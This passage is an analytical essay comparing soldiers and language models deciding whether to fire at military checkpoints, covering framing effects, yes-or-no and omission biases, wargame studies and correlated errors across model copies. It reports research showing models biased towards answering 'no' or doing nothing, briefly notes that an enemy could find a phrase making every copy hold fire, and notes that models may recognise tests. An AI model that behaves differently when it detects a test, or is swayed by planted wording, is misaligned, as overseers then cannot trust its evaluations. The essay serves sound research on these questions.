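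Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected a different kind of evidence in their book *Noise* (2021). In one study, 208 American federal judges read 16 invented cases and agreed unanimously in only three of them on whether to imprison the offender. The average sentence was seven years, and the average difference between two randomly chosen judges was nearly four. In another study, 22 physicians assessed the same 13 X-ray images of heart arteries twice, months apart. They disagreed with their own earlier assessment of the blockage between 63% and 92% of the time.

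Only the physicians' result resembles run-to-run variation. The judges' result measures disagreement between people, which is closest to disagreement between models such as Claude and GPT. Citing the judges to excuse a model's flip rate therefore compares two different things. Judges' sentences and physicians' assessments of blockages also have many possible values, so they leave more room for disagreement than a choice between "engage" and "hold". Differences between judges still matter to defendants, because which judge they get is a matter of luck. An army that used the same model at every checkpoint would remove that kind of luck.

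The evidence that fatigue affects judges' decisions is well known but disputed. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost none during each session, then recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually fare worse, tended to be heard last before the break. Tiredness or hunger may have had some effect, but probably a smaller one.

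### Officers deciding on force

Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, asked American officers and defence civilians whether to approve airstrikes. In the hardest decisions, where the target was valuable and many civilian casualties were expected, participants who read that their side was losing were more supportive of attacking. Roblyer found a similar pattern in six years of Israeli attacks during the second Intifada.

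This may not be a framing effect. A losing army may gain more by destroying a valuable target, so an officer could cite the state of the war as a reason. The same doubt applies to Payne's (2025) experiment on five models in *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*. In a border dispute, the models chose to match the other side's force in 74.8% of answers when the scenario emphasised losses and 32.5% when it emphasised gains. The difference disappeared when Payne reduced the choices to mathematics. But in a sports scenario from the same experiment, the gain version described a tied game and the loss version a 15-point deficit, so the facts differed as well as the emphasis. Payne tested only models and Roblyer tested only people, so the two studies can't show which are more susceptible to framing.

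Older research on officers is more limited. Hayden and Thomas (1982), in *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, surveyed about 300 US Army officers, who accepted more risk in combat decisions than in financial ones. Winger (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, examined the 1976 crisis after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes. Winger argues that civilian and military authorities assessed the risks differently because their responsibilities gave them different reference points. This difference may reflect a disagreement about priorities more than a mistake by either side.

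The most relevant human evidence concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) compared officers, legal and moral experts, and laypeople. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants included 234 American and Israeli officers and 289 academics, who judged how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in two scenarios. The officers and experts responded sensibly to relevant facts but did not converge on an answer. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

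A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. This is a serious problem for civilians, whose survival may depend on which officer is on duty. But the officers seem to have agreed on which facts mattered and disagreed only about the threshold. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a study of 331 legal experts, likewise found that judgments about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. A model that changes its answer because "engage" has moved to the top of a list is responding to something irrelevant, which is harder to defend.

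### Models and people on the same cases

The main direct comparison in a military setting is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which used the Taiwan wargame that Shrivastava and colleagues later reused. It compared 107 national-security experts, playing in 21 teams, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. Each model simulated whole teams. The study found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts on 13 of the 21 possible actions, and between GPT-4 and the experts on eight.

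Lamparth and colleagues later enlarged the study to 214 experts in 48 teams and added GPT-4o. They found no significant difference between the experts and the model on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This does not prove that the experts and models behave alike, and GPT-3.5, the best match by this count, was also more prone than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. The study compared what teams tended to choose but did not put the same team through the same crisis twice, so it gives no human flip rate.

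People and models differ more clearly on moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with three samples of 285 to 491 people. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Most models were also biased towards answering "no". A model with that bias might answer "no" both when a soldier asks whether to fire on a truck and when the soldier asks whether to let it through.

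404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, switching between the two ways of asking moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In other questions, people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also helped about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

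Training for use as a chatbot seems to cause both biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version before that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Developers might therefore be able to remove the biases, though they would have to decide whether to. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people should judge a bias by how well it works in practice. A preference for inaction would spare many farmers on an ordinary road, but a preference for the word "no" has no such benefit.

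Newer models still have this problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models in 23 configurations on 20 dilemmas, asking whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Each configuration had at least one measurable bias towards a word, a position, a label or a type of verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning had the largest gap. It endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no". With reasoning, the gap shrank by 70 points. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting.

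A near-zero gap can be misleading, however. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, but that test could not separate a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed from the effect of the words themselves. When Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, Luna still tended to affirm the proposal, with a strength of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. More reasoning reduced this to 0.22.

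Huang also found a promising remedy, which was to have models state their decisions in their own words and have two other models classify the answers. The two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. An operator could use this method to stop answer labels from affecting a decision, but it would not protect against changes in the report's wording, which Huang kept fixed.

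Some comparisons between models and people may partly measure the effect of the question's format. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views did not hold. Giving people and models identical questions doesn't solve this problem, because the labels may affect only the models.

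Much of the military evidence has no human baseline. The nuclear benchmark, Touchent's study of launch decisions and Chupilkin's test of willingness to go to war included only models. Researchers could fill this gap by giving soldiers the checkpoint test proposed earlier for models, then having them judge reworded versions of the same reports weeks later, mixed with new reports so that they would be less likely to remember their answers. Until then, claims about whether soldiers or current models are more consistent are mostly guesses.

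### One mistake at a hundred checkpoints

Even if a soldier and a model changed their answers equally often, their mistakes would add up differently. An army that uses one model at 100 checkpoints is in effect posting the same officer to all of them, so any bias in the model's judgments could recur at every checkpoint.

Imagine that a new kind of farm trailer appears, and one truck towing it reaches each of the 100 checkpoints on the same day. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of firing on it. The expected number of wrongful attacks is five whoever decides, but the spread depends on how closely the errors are correlated:

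$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}$$

where $n$ is the number of checkpoints, $p$ is the chance of an error at each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors at any two.

| Correlation between errors | Expected wrongful attacks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

If errors are uncorrelated, a day with 20 wrongful attacks would almost never happen. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 95% chance of no wrongful attacks that day and a 5% chance of 100.

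Real officers do not judge independently, because they share training, rumours and fear after a bombing. The gap between Israeli and American officers suggests that national doctrine or experience also shapes their judgments. Copies of a model can also differ from one another, since they receive different reports and may make different random draws. But they share every weight, so their errors are probably much more closely correlated than officers' errors. Some remedies for inconsistency increase this correlation. A temperature of zero and a standard form make each copy steadier, but they also make all the copies misjudge the same truck.

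Telling copies of a model to think differently may not make their decisions more varied. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. Newer models may follow such descriptions better. Using models from several companies only partly solves the problem because, as the evidence on voting showed, they often make the same mistakes. An enemy who finds a phrase that makes one copy hold fire can also use it at every other checkpoint that runs the same model.

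One advantage of shared errors is that engineers can correct all the copies at once, while retraining 100 officers takes longer and works less evenly. On balance, this difference in shared errors still favours human decision-makers. Better models won't necessarily reduce that advantage, since more accurate models have tended to share more of their errors.

### Asking questions and answering for the result

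A soldier who doesn't understand an order can ask about it. For example, a sergeant might ask the night before a shift whether the rule on vehicles that fail to slow applies to the school bus with bad brakes, and the captain's answer would settle the case for everyone at the briefing. Neither a soldier nor a model has time to ask with 13 seconds left, so asking helps only if the soldier notices the ambiguity beforehand.

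In the wargame, the models made decisions without that conversation. The briefing listed the players' priorities as protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 did not, although it became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. A human staff officer could have asked the president how much risk to the crew was acceptable to avoid a war.

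Newer models will probably erode this human advantage faster than any other. A current model can read a set of rules, list the cases they leave unclear and ask a captain about them before deployment. An army would still have to check whether the model found the important gaps and whether its list changed when someone reworded the rules.

Soldiers can be held responsible in a way that models can't, and technical progress won't remove this advantage. A court can punish a soldier who fires recklessly, but it can't punish a model. The person who deployed the model can be held responsible instead, but that is fair only if the person could foresee what it would do.

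Responsibility doesn't necessarily make people more consistent. One theory Mayiwar discusses predicts that people who must justify their decisions will resist bias better, yet professionals whose work involves deciding for others were still influenced by framing. Their choices were hypothetical and nobody faced punishment, so this is weak evidence about a soldier who might go to prison. The threat of punishment also can't help a farmer who has already been killed. People can reasonably reject lethal machines because no one would be held responsible for the killing, but that is a separate argument, which would apply equally to a perfectly consistent machine.

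### Knowing a soldier and testing a model

Commanders live and train with their soldiers, so they can learn that one sergeant becomes nervous after dark and another is careless when tired, and change the roster accordingly. The causes of human variation are often visible in this way, unlike the wordings that cause a model to err. Lamparth and colleagues describe differences in models' behaviour as having "seemingly arcane causes, unlike in humans".

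Their wargame gives a rough measure of how well earlier behaviour predicts later behaviour. The table, from the enlarged version, shows how often teams acted aggressively in the second stage. "Aggressive" is defined broadly here and includes cyber operations and intelligence gathering.

| Players | After an aggressive first stage | After a de-escalatory first stage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
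| Human experts | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |

The experts' first-stage choices were a better guide to their second-stage choices than was the case for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, though not clearly better than for GPT-4. The human figures are uncertain by up to 15 points. GPT-4o's second-stage choices were also easy to predict without seeing the first stage, because they were nearly always aggressive.

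Familiarity can also create false confidence. *Noise* describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Captains may similarly overestimate how well they know their sergeants. Even so, shared experience probably gives the soldier a modest advantage over the model. Newer models could reduce that advantage if their remaining errors became rare and easy to describe, but an army that replaces its model every few months keeps losing what its commanders have learned about the old one.

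A model is much easier to test than a person. Huang's experiment used 1.35 million trials. An officer who judged one case a minute for eight hours a day would need more than seven years to complete that many. Unlike a frozen model, the officer would also tire, remember earlier cases and change over that time. Testers can also repeat a case involving a truck with the colour, the light or a single word changed, and find faults that neither they nor the model's designers suspected.

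The advantage is smaller than it appears from the number of trials. Huang points out that the main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas, however often the models repeated them. Huang also documents a hosted model whose behaviour changed under the same name. The advantage could shrink further if newer models get better at recognising tests, though officers too may behave differently when they know an examiner is watching.

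### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

The double-standard objection is hardest to answer if the model kills fewer innocent people. Suppose 100 checkpoints each see 200 harmless vehicles a day, and soldiers wrongly fire on 3 in 10,000 of them while the model wrongly fires on 1 in 10,000. Soldiers would then make six wrongful attacks a day and the model two. A commander who rejected the model because its answers sometimes varied would have to justify four more wrongful attacks a day.

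Correlated errors complicate the choice but don't necessarily reverse it. An average of two wrongful attacks a day could mean 49 days without any, followed by one with 100. That cluster might be easier to stop than the soldiers' scattered mistakes. If officers noticed the pattern and disconnected every gun after the tenth attack, the average would fall to one every five days. But if all the guns fired within the same few minutes, or nobody checked who had been in the trucks, nobody would stop the other 90 attacks.

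None of these studies measured how often soldiers or models make wrongful attacks. The objection is a good reason for armies to measure both, under the same conditions and with the same reports, but it doesn't justify assuming that models would make fewer.
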